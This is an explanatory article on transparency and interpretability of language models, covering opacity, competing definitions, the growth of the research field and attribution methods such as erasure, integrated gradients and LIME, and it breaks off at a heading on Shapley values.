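# Transparency of AI systems: what it means and how computational linguists have studied it

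## Why is it hard to see how a language system reaches its output?

In artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the degree to which the people concerned can understand what a system does, how it works and what its developers built it from, though researchers also use the word in several narrower senses. Transparency matters to computational linguistics, the study and processing of language by computer, because the public now uses the field's systems to translate, summarise and answer questions. The inner workings of most of these systems are very hard to understand. A much smaller system, which a reader can check with pencil and paper, helps to show why.

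Suppose a program has to decide whether a film review is favourable. It gives each word a numerical weight, which is −2 for "dull", +3 for "superb" and 0 for every other word. For the review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", the weights add up to −2 + 3 = +1. The program then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any sum z into a number between 0 and 1. For z = 1, this is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The program therefore calculates a 73 per cent probability that the review is favourable and, since this is more than half, labels it favourable.

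Anyone can now test how each word affects the result. Removing "dull" would raise the sum to 3 and the probability to 0.95, while removing "superb" would lower them to −2 and 0.12. The program's faults are also easy to find. "The plot was superb but the acting was dull" also gets 0.73, because word order doesn't affect the sum, and "The acting was not superb" gets 0.95, because "not" has no weight.

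The method is logistic regression. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a longer example. Their program uses six features, each with an illustrative weight, to represent a review of 66 words and punctuation marks.

| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.50 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
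| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

With a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.83 and the probability is 0.70. The last row, which shows the contribution of the review's length, is odd. Without it, the sum drops to −2.1 and the probability to 0.11. The program calls the review favourable largely because of its length, and a developer who doesn't want this can see which number to change.

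In practice, a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights, not a person. A developer collects reviews that people have already labelled, and the procedure adjusts the weights to fit them. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. For the film program, the number for a word is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, multiplied by the number of times the word occurs. If a person had labelled the review above as positive, which counts as 1, the difference would be 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "superb" goes from 3 to 3.027 and that of "dull" from −2 to −1.973. The weight of "the", which occurs twice, goes from 0 to 0.054, although the word has no bearing on the quality of a film.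 Unfavourable reviews, in which "the" is just as common, will lower its weight again.

Before statistical methods took over, people wrote the rules of language systems by hand, but this alone did not make the systems transparent. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) date the dominance of these symbolic approaches, which used explicit grammars and rules, from roughly 1965 to the early 1990s. A single rule is easier to read than a weight. For example, a rule might call a text positive if "love" occurs in it without "don't" coming before it. But language is full of exceptions, and every new rule can change the effect of the old ones. Jurafsky and Martin name these interactions as one reason why people find it hard to write rules that work across many situations. As a rule system grew, a reader might understand any line of it and still fail to predict what the whole system would do with a new sentence.

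### How a language model works

Large language models have replaced both kinds of system for most purposes. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a user can judge a film review this way by giving the model a text such as "The sentiment of the sentence 'The plot was dull but the acting was superb' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The model may well give the same answer as the film program, but it reaches that answer in a very different way.

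First the system cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its index number in a fixed vocabulary. In English most tokens are whole words, but a 12-word German title that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example becomes 27 tokens. A reader can still follow this step, because anyone with the vocabulary can look up the token for each number.

Next the system replaces each index with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token inside the network. The textbook prints a shorter example of 50 numbers, which begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. A reader can no longer say what a single number stands for. The −1.095 in third place can't be read the way the −2 beside "dull" could, as two units of evidence against the film. El Zini and Awad (2022), in their survey *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, explain that the same position in a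 dense embedding holds a non-zero value for words of quite different types and subjects, so a value there cannot indicate any particular meaning or grammatical property.

The numbers in an embedding carry meaning when taken together. If we treat each embedding as a point in space, words with similar meanings lie close to each other, so "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup". But a reader can't tell what each number represents on its own. Another difficulty, called superposition, arises further inside the network. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a forum post, illustrates it with a layer of three neurons, which are small computing units. Three features of the input can have a neuron each. If the network does better by storing more than three, the features have to share neurons, so a neuron need not stand for any one thing. Sharing reduces accuracy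 only slightly as long as each feature is rarely active.

Embeddings of single tokens are not enough, because words depend on their neighbours. "Bank" may refer to the side of a river or to a financial institution, an example that O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, a set of lecture slides, uses to show the role of context. The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, handles this with a mechanism called attention. From the numbers at each token position the model computes three further lists: a query, which encodes what information is relevant at that position, a key, which encodes what kind of information the position holds, and a value, which is the information that it passes on. The lecture slides *Language Modeling, Transformers* give the output at position i as

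output_i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j

where q, k and v are the query, key and value and d is the length of the key. The dot product q · k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so that a query and a key that match well get a high score. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. To take an invented case with only three positions, suppose that at "superb" the scaled scores for "acting", "dull" and "the" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new list of numbers at "superb" is then 67 per cent the value list of "acting", 24 per cent that of "dull" and 9 per cent that of "the". These shares are the attention weights, and they look like a statement of which words mattered, though researchers disagree about whether they are one.

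The result then passes through a network of computing units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and transforms the sum. Jurafsky and Martin compare a neural network to a stack of logistic regression classifiers, so each unit does much the same sum as the film program. But in the film program a weight multiplies the count of a known word, while in the second layer of a stack it multiplies an output of the first layer, which nobody has a name for. The third layer in turn takes its inputs from the second, and a transformer repeats attention and the unit network through many such layers. A person could in principle check the arithmetic at every step, but this would explain very little.

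After its last layer, the model gives each possible next token a probability. In the textbook's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. If it picks "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. The system repeats these steps until it generates a special token that marks the end of the response. It may pick a token other than the most probable one, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

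### How training sets the numbers

The network's parameters are the numbers set during its training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion of them. Reading them out at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years.

Gradient descent sets the parameters, as it did in the film program, but in several stages described by Jurafsky and Martin. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after a wrong guess the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. A model at this stage can continue text plausibly but is bad at following instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early model in OpenAI's GPT family responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

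Later training corrects this. In instruction tuning, the model learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. A further stage rewards the model for answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

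All four stages act on the same parameters. Developers can describe the goal of each stage and the data that went into it, but they don't choose the value of any individual parameter or write down what it is for. Each value results from a very long series of small corrections, like the one that moved "the" from 0 to 0.054. Individual parameters therefore have no documentation, which is a large part of why nobody can simply look up how the system reaches its output.

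### Three sources of opacity

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) discusses several obstacles to transparency, three of which concern the model itself: its complexity, the scale of its training data, and the secrecy of its owner. A system may have one of these problems without the others. If a firm kept the film program secret, its customers could not see how it works, though the firm itself could check it in a minute. An engineer at a company that trains large language models has full access to the parameters but cannot tell from them how the model reaches its output.

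Complexity makes it hard to see how a language system reaches its output. Liao and Wortman Vaughan wrote in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of a large language model's knowledge or of the reasoning behind its output, and that even experts did not fully understand the transformer. As a result, a model's makers cannot fully anticipate what it will be able to do until they observe it on particular inputs. In the strict sense, a model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even when they have all its parameters.

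The training data are a separate problem, even though each document in them is legible. Llama 3.1 405B learned from over 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 95,000 years to read at five tokens a second without a break. Much of the text for open models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages. Liao and Wortman Vaughan point out that thorough documentation of how developers assembled such data is usually missing.

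A survey of the training data would also have to cover what developers removed. They filter the text for quality and offensive language, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the filters often wrongly flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. The data used later in training also have defects. One preference dataset includes a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the response marked as better claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

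Even with a complete inventory of the training data, the data's effect on the model would be uncertain. Jurafsky and Martin describe a model that is repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" and comes to associate professors only with men. No single document causes this kind of association, and deleting any one would change almost nothing. Liao and Wortman Vaughan considered it an open question how the characteristics of training data affect what a model can do.

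Secrecy differs from the other two obstacles because somebody has the missing information. The owner of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the parameters private and lets people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. According to Liao and Wortman Vaughan, owners often also withhold the number of parameters, the size, make-up and origin of the training data, and the resources used for training. Outsiders can only send in text and study the output. They may not even know the full input, because the operator of a chat service normally places a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The owner can also update the model without giving details, so a finding from last month may no longer hold. Better analysis will not remove this obstacle, and Liao and Wortman Vaughan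 doubt that it will go away without policy and regulation.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters. (Strictly, weights are only the parameters that multiply inputs, but here the term covers all of them.) Anyone with sufficient hardware can run such a model, record every number it computes, change some of those numbers and see how this affects the output. They can also keep a copy that updates won't alter. Much of the research on models' internal states would be impossible without this access.

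Yet publishing a model's weights removes only part of the secrecy. A developer can release every parameter and still withhold the training text, the filters, the preference judgements and the reasons for choosing them, and nobody can read these off the parameters. Publishing the weights also doesn't oblige other companies to disclose how they change the model. A firm may train it further on its own data, add a system prompt and connect it to a search engine, and its customers know none of this unless the firm tells them.

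## What do researchers mean by transparency, and what kinds of work follow?

Researchers disagree on whether publishing a model's weights makes it transparent, and much of the disagreement is about what "transparent" means. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) call "transparency" a suitcase word because it holds so many ideas, and they list seven definitions from different fields. One requires disclosing whatever others need to reproduce a system's performance. Another, from the study of data collection, requires telling consumers, in language they understand, how a firm gathers their data. A firm could meet either definition without meeting the other. Mei and colleagues complain that this ambiguity leads policymakers to make vague demands and engineers to respond with solutions that may not address the underlying concern.

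### Definitions that conflict

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tried to separate some of these ideas. He found that many papers described models as interpretable without defining the term, and that researchers used it to mean different things. Some wanted to know how a model works, which Lipton calls transparency. Others wanted a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a trained model's output and may be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model works. For example, a diagnosis program might support its diagnosis by showing the doctor similar cases. People also give post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, although nobody can follow what their brains did.

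Lipton looks for transparency at three levels: the whole model, its parts and the learning algorithm. He calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the parameters in a reasonable time. The film-review program has only two weights, so it easily meets this definition. For larger models, the answer can depend on whether we measure the size of the model or the length of one calculation. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have over a million end points, so a person could follow any one decision in a few minutes but could never take in the whole tree.

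A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The film program passes this test too, but a network that works on embeddings does not. Lipton warns that even readable weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

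Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A model can be transparent in this sense but not in others. For example, a linear model with 100,000 weights may be decomposable and have a proof that its training converges, but still be far too large for a person to work through.

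Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) make a different distinction in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, their study of a program that summarises news articles. They propose that transparency is about what is happening inside a model, while explainability is about why it produced a given output. In the film program, a single sum shows both. In a large model, a researcher might know that one component attends mostly to place names without knowing why a particular summary leaves out a city. Baan and colleagues want both kinds of account to be easy to understand, which they call interpretability, and accurate about the model, which they call faithfulness. They admit that they can't state the exact difference between transparency and explainability.

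These authors disagree even about which term is broader. In Lipton's paper, interpretability is the general term and transparency is one form of it. Baan and colleagues treat interpretability as a standard for judging transparency. Mei and colleagues, who include Lipton, list interpretability as one of the seven perspectives from which people define transparency. The sentence "transparency requires interpretability" is therefore true by definition for Baan and colleagues, but false for a researcher who uses "transparency" to mean the disclosure of data collection.

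Liao and Wortman Vaughan define transparency as enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of a system. They focus on the information developers should disclose, while acknowledging that other researchers study the social and normative sides of transparency. They also separate a functional understanding, of what a system can do, from a mechanistic understanding, of how it works. A lawyer who has learned that a model invents court cases can act on that functional understanding without knowing the mechanism. The appropriate understanding depends on the person and their goal. A developer choosing a model needs different information from a novelist editing with it, or from a public figure worried about how a search engine describes them.

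Mei and colleagues also judge transparency by the information people receive. They sort uses of the word by whether it refers to data, the system or its outputs, and apply one ideal to all three. Information should be user-appropriate, meaning that its recipient can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should be user-centred, meaning that it helps explain the behaviour users see in their own dealings with the system. And it should be honest, meaning true, as comprehensive as necessary and not intended to deceive. These aims can conflict. As Mei and colleagues note, too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust, so a developer who adds detail for completeness may make the information harder to use.

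The deepest difference between these definitions is whether transparency requires an audience. Lipton treats it as a property of a model, which a model could have even if nobody had access to it. For Liao and Wortman Vaughan, as for Mei and colleagues, transparency is always transparency to somebody.

### Three test cases

The definitions give quite different results when applied to three examples: an open-weight language model whose workings nobody understands, a published list of 5,000 if-then rules that an office uses to reject applications, and a scoring formula that is as short as the film program but kept secret by its owner.

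| Definition of transparency | Open-weight model | Published rule list | Secret formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: a person can work through the whole model | No | No | Yes |
| Lipton: every part has an intuitive explanation | No | Yes, if the rules use plain terms | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful |
| Baan and colleagues: it is clear what happens inside | No | In part | Yes, but only to the owner |
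| Liao and Wortman Vaughan: the relevant people can form an appropriate understanding | Only with further information | Only with further information | No |
| Mei and colleagues: information is user-appropriate, user-centred and honest | No | Not without a guide for applicants | No |

Baan and colleagues write that simply providing all of a model's parameters, along with the training procedure, "appears to be cheating", because a transparent model should also be understandable to some degree. Other researchers use "transparent" to describe access. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, describe open-weight models as having a transparent architecture and accessible weights, and they place models on a range from fully open to entirely opaque. In their usage, releasing a model makes it less opaque, but a release alone doesn't change opacity in the strict sense,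 which concerns whether people can follow the computation. "Open" is the clearer word for access because it doesn't suggest that anyone understands the model.

The rule list has the opposite problem, because a person can read each rule but can't take in the whole list. Suppose the office goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits. An applicant who falls under rule 4,812 would have to check that none of the previous 4,811 rules applied, which would take more than 13 hours at ten seconds a rule. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people often assume that rules are transparent and neural networks are not. The office could still name the deciding rule in each rejection letter, which would give the applicant a usable explanation of that decision but not an understanding of the system.

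The secret formula is transparent by both of Lipton's tests in the table, but this does little for the people it scores, who can't see it. Lipton mentions credit scores, which the American company FICO produces with models trained by logistic regression, the method of the film program. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method, but applicants can't check the sum without the weights. Besides profit, owners may keep a formula secret to make it harder to manipulate. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no more likely to repay a loan, and a published formula would make such tricks easier. An owner who worries about this could still show the formula to an auditor.

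So the remedy depends on which problem a system has. The owner of the formula could solve most of the problem today by disclosing one line of arithmetic, and the office could rewrite its letters. The developer of the language model has already disclosed the parameters, so further understanding has to come from research.

### Kinds of work

Computational linguists have worked on transparency in all of these senses, usually in separate lines of work. One line tries to explain why a system gave a particular output. Researchers may score how much each part of the input contributed (feature attribution), select a passage that is enough to justify the output (a rationale), or have a model generate reasons for the output in ordinary language (a free-text explanation). Most of this work is post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense, and it addresses the "why" question of Baan and colleagues.

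Other researchers analyse a model's internal states to find out how it works. They train small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a state contains information such as a word's part of speech. They also change a state and observe how the output changes, or look for circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out one computation. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, connect much of this research to the field's history. Developers of older systems supplied linguistic concepts as features, whereas a neural network receives only text, so linguists want to know whether and how it captures those concepts.

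Researchers can also gain a functional understanding of a system by studying what it does without looking inside. Søgaard and colleagues, for example, tested parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, on text without punctuation. The neural parsers were more sensitive to the change than the previous generation of parsers. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) describe this experiment in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, along with many other studies of natural language processing (NLP), the engineering side of computational linguistics. Some of the researchers they cover wrote collections of test sentences, each with a known linguistic difficulty, to find out where a model fails.

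The most direct way to make a model transparent in Lipton's sense is to build it from readable parts. Alishahi and colleagues mention networks with separate variables for properties such as part of speech and tense, which make it easier to see what the network has inferred about a sentence. But developers have not found a way to make large language models interpretable by design. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that post-hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available for these models, although they prefer an interpretable model wherever one is feasible.

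Documentation records what went into a system and what its makers know about it. Developers write datasheets for collections of text and model cards for trained models. Hohensinner and colleagues, who reviewed 95 publications from 2016 to March 2025, distinguish provenance, a record of where data came from and how people processed it, from traceability, the ability to link an output to the data behind it. A developer with perfect provenance records might still be unable to trace any output to its data, because the model's parameters contain no references to the training documents.

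Researchers also run user studies to learn whether any of these products helps the people who receive them. Although these lines of work have separate literatures, they depend on each other. For instance, Mei and colleagues observe that a developer may need interpretability research before writing an honest description of an opaque model, because even experts often don't know how such a model reaches its output.

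*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on explaining language models into local explanations of individual predictions, global analyses of a model's behaviour and knowledge, and mechanistic work on the structures that produce the output. These categories are convenient for research on models, but they have no obvious place for the secret formula, which needs to be disclosed rather than analysed.

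### How the work has grown

Belinkov and Glass point out that researchers were analysing neural networks for language before the recent revival of deep learning. These researchers had no regular meeting of their own until October 2018, when Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop at the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The workshop received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The four main themes were changing the input to see how performance suffers, testing what information researchers can decode from internal states, designing networks that are easier to explain, and training networks on simplified or formal languages.

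The workshop has taken place every year since. BlackboxNLP (2025), the eighth edition, held in Suzhou, China, received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, along with shared-task contributions. Its list of topics still includes probes, formal languages and interpretable architectures, but it now opens with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer particular properties of a model. The list also covers memorisation, reasoning, methods of steering a model's output, and how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

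Submissions rose only modestly, from 75 to 99 in seven years, but by then much of the work was appearing at the main conferences. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted the papers in the interpretability and analysis track at EMNLP and at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, an increase of 78 per cent and the fastest growth among the tracks they compared. They define the subfield broadly, to include any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of language systems. This includes studies of robustness, so the figures are not limited to papers that examine a system's inner workings.

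To find out whether other researchers used this work, Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph. They started with all papers from the two conferences between 2018 and 2023 and added every paper that cited or was cited by one of these, for a total of 185,384 papers. When an analysis paper and a machine translation paper are drawn at random from the 2023 conferences, the analysis paper has more citations in 57.1 per cent of cases. Only papers on ethics and on large language models ranked above analysis papers on this measure that year.

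They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, which indicates how much it connects different parts of the field. Analysis papers ranked second on this measure, behind papers on large language models. Most citations to analysis papers came from outside the subfield, though this was also true of other subfields. This finding is partly an estimate, because a classifier predicted the topic of most papers from their titles and abstracts. In two checks, it distinguished analysis papers from others with accuracies of 78.1 and 87.8 per cent.

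ACL has since given the subject more prominence by making "Explainability of NLP Models" the special theme of its 2026 meeting in San Diego, according to the call for papers on its *Main Conference* page. The organisers define explainability as methods that make a model's internal decision-making transparent and understandable to people. The terms remain unsettled, however. The organisers keep the theme separate from the regular track on interpretability and analysis, yet they ask for theme papers that focus on the internal workings of models, which many papers in the regular track also study. The programme of ACL (2026) also included a panel on academic and industrial views of explainability, with Tal Linzen, a founder of BlackboxNLP, among the speakers.

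### Does the work yield usable advice?

Mosbach and colleagues designed their study partly to test the criticism that interpretability and analysis research seldom tells anyone how to build a better model. Besides building the citation graph, they surveyed 138 people in the field, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. Of all respondents, 133 considered this research important and only nine said it had no effect on their own work. Among those outside the subfield, 60 per cent said it gave them research ideas and 65 per cent said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do.

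Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited papers. Over a third proposed new methods, which is further evidence against the complaint. Some of these methods gave a model worked examples in its prompt, based on an analysis of why such examples help. Others aimed to reduce bias and relied on collections of sentences that test for stereotypes.

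This shows that analysis can lead to new methods, but not how often it does, since the authors picked these papers because they drew heavily on analysis work. Their two examples also concern the behaviour of models more than their internal states, so someone who doubts that looking inside a model is useful could accept both without changing their mind.

Other results in the same study support the critics. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not strongly influenced by any analysis paper, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that findings from analysis probably don't drive the most influential work. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without the subfield, but not impossible. While 72 per cent called it very important for research on bias, 31 per cent called it unimportant for engineering large language models. Respondents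 who read and used the most analysis work gave it less credit for progress than those who knew it less well. They may be better judges, but Mosbach and colleagues suggest that outsiders may see only the best papers.

The survey provides little evidence about industry. PhD students made up 41.3 per cent of the sample, and only one respondent was a practitioner who did not do research. People who care about the subject were probably also more willing to answer.

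When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified picture. The next most common complaints were about practical use, improvements to models and actionable results. But several respondents rejected the premise that analysis has to improve performance, and valued understanding language models for its own sake, as scientists do in other fields. This is a fair reply to a demand for better models, but a weaker defence for researchers who promise explanations to doctors, customers or regulators, because they may fail to deliver them.

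Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise promises of this kind, but exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. They used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77 per cent proposed new methods, 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 per cent included a user study. Only 2 per cent dealt with tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Most of the papers came from outside computational linguistics, but the researchers report similar broad trends at ACL. The figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88 per cent of the 25 cases checked.

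Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what explanations are for and how to judge them. One could object that deep learning itself advanced by trial and error, ahead of theory. They reply that its developers could see their error rates fall, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of progress in explanation. Their reply seems right for explanations meant to help people make decisions, unless researchers test those decisions.

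They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, which is in tension with the authors' claim that explanations rarely influence real work. The authors warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. People's reports that an explanation helped them are weak evidence if they can't check the explanation.

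Mosbach and colleagues also found that about a tenth of the answers on what was missing concerned the lack of agreed, trustworthy methods. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026), due to meet in Budapest in late October, are addressing part of this problem. Their call for papers includes a new special track on reproducibility and reliability. In the accompanying challenge, they invite participants to check how robust published results are, for example by examining the strength of the baselines, including random and trivial ones, and by exploring how well the findings hold for other datasets and languages.

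## Which words in the input led to the output?

Computational linguists most often explain a single output by scoring parts of the input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers, 29 of which used such scores, including attention weights. In the film-review program, each word adds exactly its count times its weight to the sum. A neural network contains no such number for each word, so researchers have to construct one, and different methods can give different scores.

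Suppose a network reads the two-word review "not bad" and gives a probability of 0.7 that it is favourable. The probability is 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone, and 0.5 for an empty text. Together the two words raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and we want to know how much each word contributes to that increase.

### Removing words

The simplest method is to delete a word and run the network again. Without "not", the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Without "bad", it falls to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.3. Each score correctly describes the effect of deleting that word. But the scores add up to 0.9, while the whole change was only 0.2, so we can't treat them as shares of the output.

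In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this method to networks that classify sentences from film reviews. They measured how much the log-likelihood of the correct label changed when they erased a word. Because they used the correct label rather than the network's own answer, a negative score marks a word that pushed the network toward a wrong label. Two such words were "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is strong praise, and "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". A developer can learn from these cases that the network relies too much on a word's usual sentiment.

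The same researchers also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, which helps when several words matter together. There may be more than one such set. In "not bad", for example, removing either word brings the probability below one half.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise a further problem with deletion in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. An altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Deleting a word from a review, for example, often leaves a sentence that no one would write.

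### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients avoid deleting anything. Training uses them to adjust the weights, but to explain an output, researchers keep the weights fixed and calculate how the output would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, approximate the score S of a label near the embedding e by a linear function:

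S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e

The absolute value of each number in w is the saliency of that position in the embedding. Calculating saliency takes little compute because standard software can find all the gradients for one output in a single call.

However, a gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, which may differ greatly from what a word contributed. Li, Chen and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word, on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. Yet the network correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative and confidently labelled the second clause alone positive. It must therefore have used the first clause, even though the gradients for those words were small.

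Sundararajan and colleagues explain one way in which this can happen. Take a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, since a small change in x has no effect, although without x the output would be 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to start from a neutral input, the baseline, and add up the gradients on the way to the actual input:

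IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, x the actual input, x′ the baseline and i one position in the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the formula multiplies it by the difference between x and x′ at position i. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

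The scores always add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline. For the film program's review containing "dull" and "superb", a natural baseline is an empty review, which has a probability of 0.5. "Superb" scores +0.69 and "dull" −0.46, which add up to 0.23, the rise from 0.5 to 0.73. For a neural network, a computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up and to use more points if they don't.

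Every score is relative to the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline with all the embeddings set to zero. No text has these embeddings, but they argue that the choice works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They also recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. The empty film review has an output of one half, so the scores account for only the 0.23 above that.

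They applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It gave high scores to sensible phrases such as "how many", but also showed that the network associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

A curved path from the baseline would also give scores that add up. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly because it gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values, and they argued that no other path does this in every case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms, each singling out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These proofs help readers who accept the axioms, but they can't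 establish that these are the properties an explanation needs.

### LIME

Computing gradients requires access to a model's parameters. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. LIME approximates the opaque model with a small linear model that only has to match it on texts similar to the one in question.

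LIME first makes many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the opaque model on every copy. It then gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Finally it fits a linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, π(z) its weight and f(z) the opaque model's output. The person using LIME limits how many words g may include, so that the result is short enough to read. The explanation is the list of these words with their weights in g, much like the weights of the film program.

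Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that labelled newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right for 94 per cent of new messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure because the test messages had the same headers.

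For "not bad" there are four possible copies. If we give the full text a weight of 1, each single word 1/2 and the empty text 1/4, the best linear model gives "not" +0.37 and "bad" +0.07. With equal weights, the numbers are +0.25 and −0.05. So whether "bad" counts for or against the review depends on the weights, which the person making the explanation chooses.

The linear model also fits poorly. With equal weights, it is wrong by 0.175 for each of the four texts because it can't represent a word that reverses the effect of another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the opaque model is highly non-linear even near the original text. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and reporting it to the user. A longer text has too many possible copies to try them all, so the explanation also depends on which ones happen to be sampled.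 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting LIME, and Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, cite evidence that its explanations can vary considerably between very similar inputs.

### Shapley values

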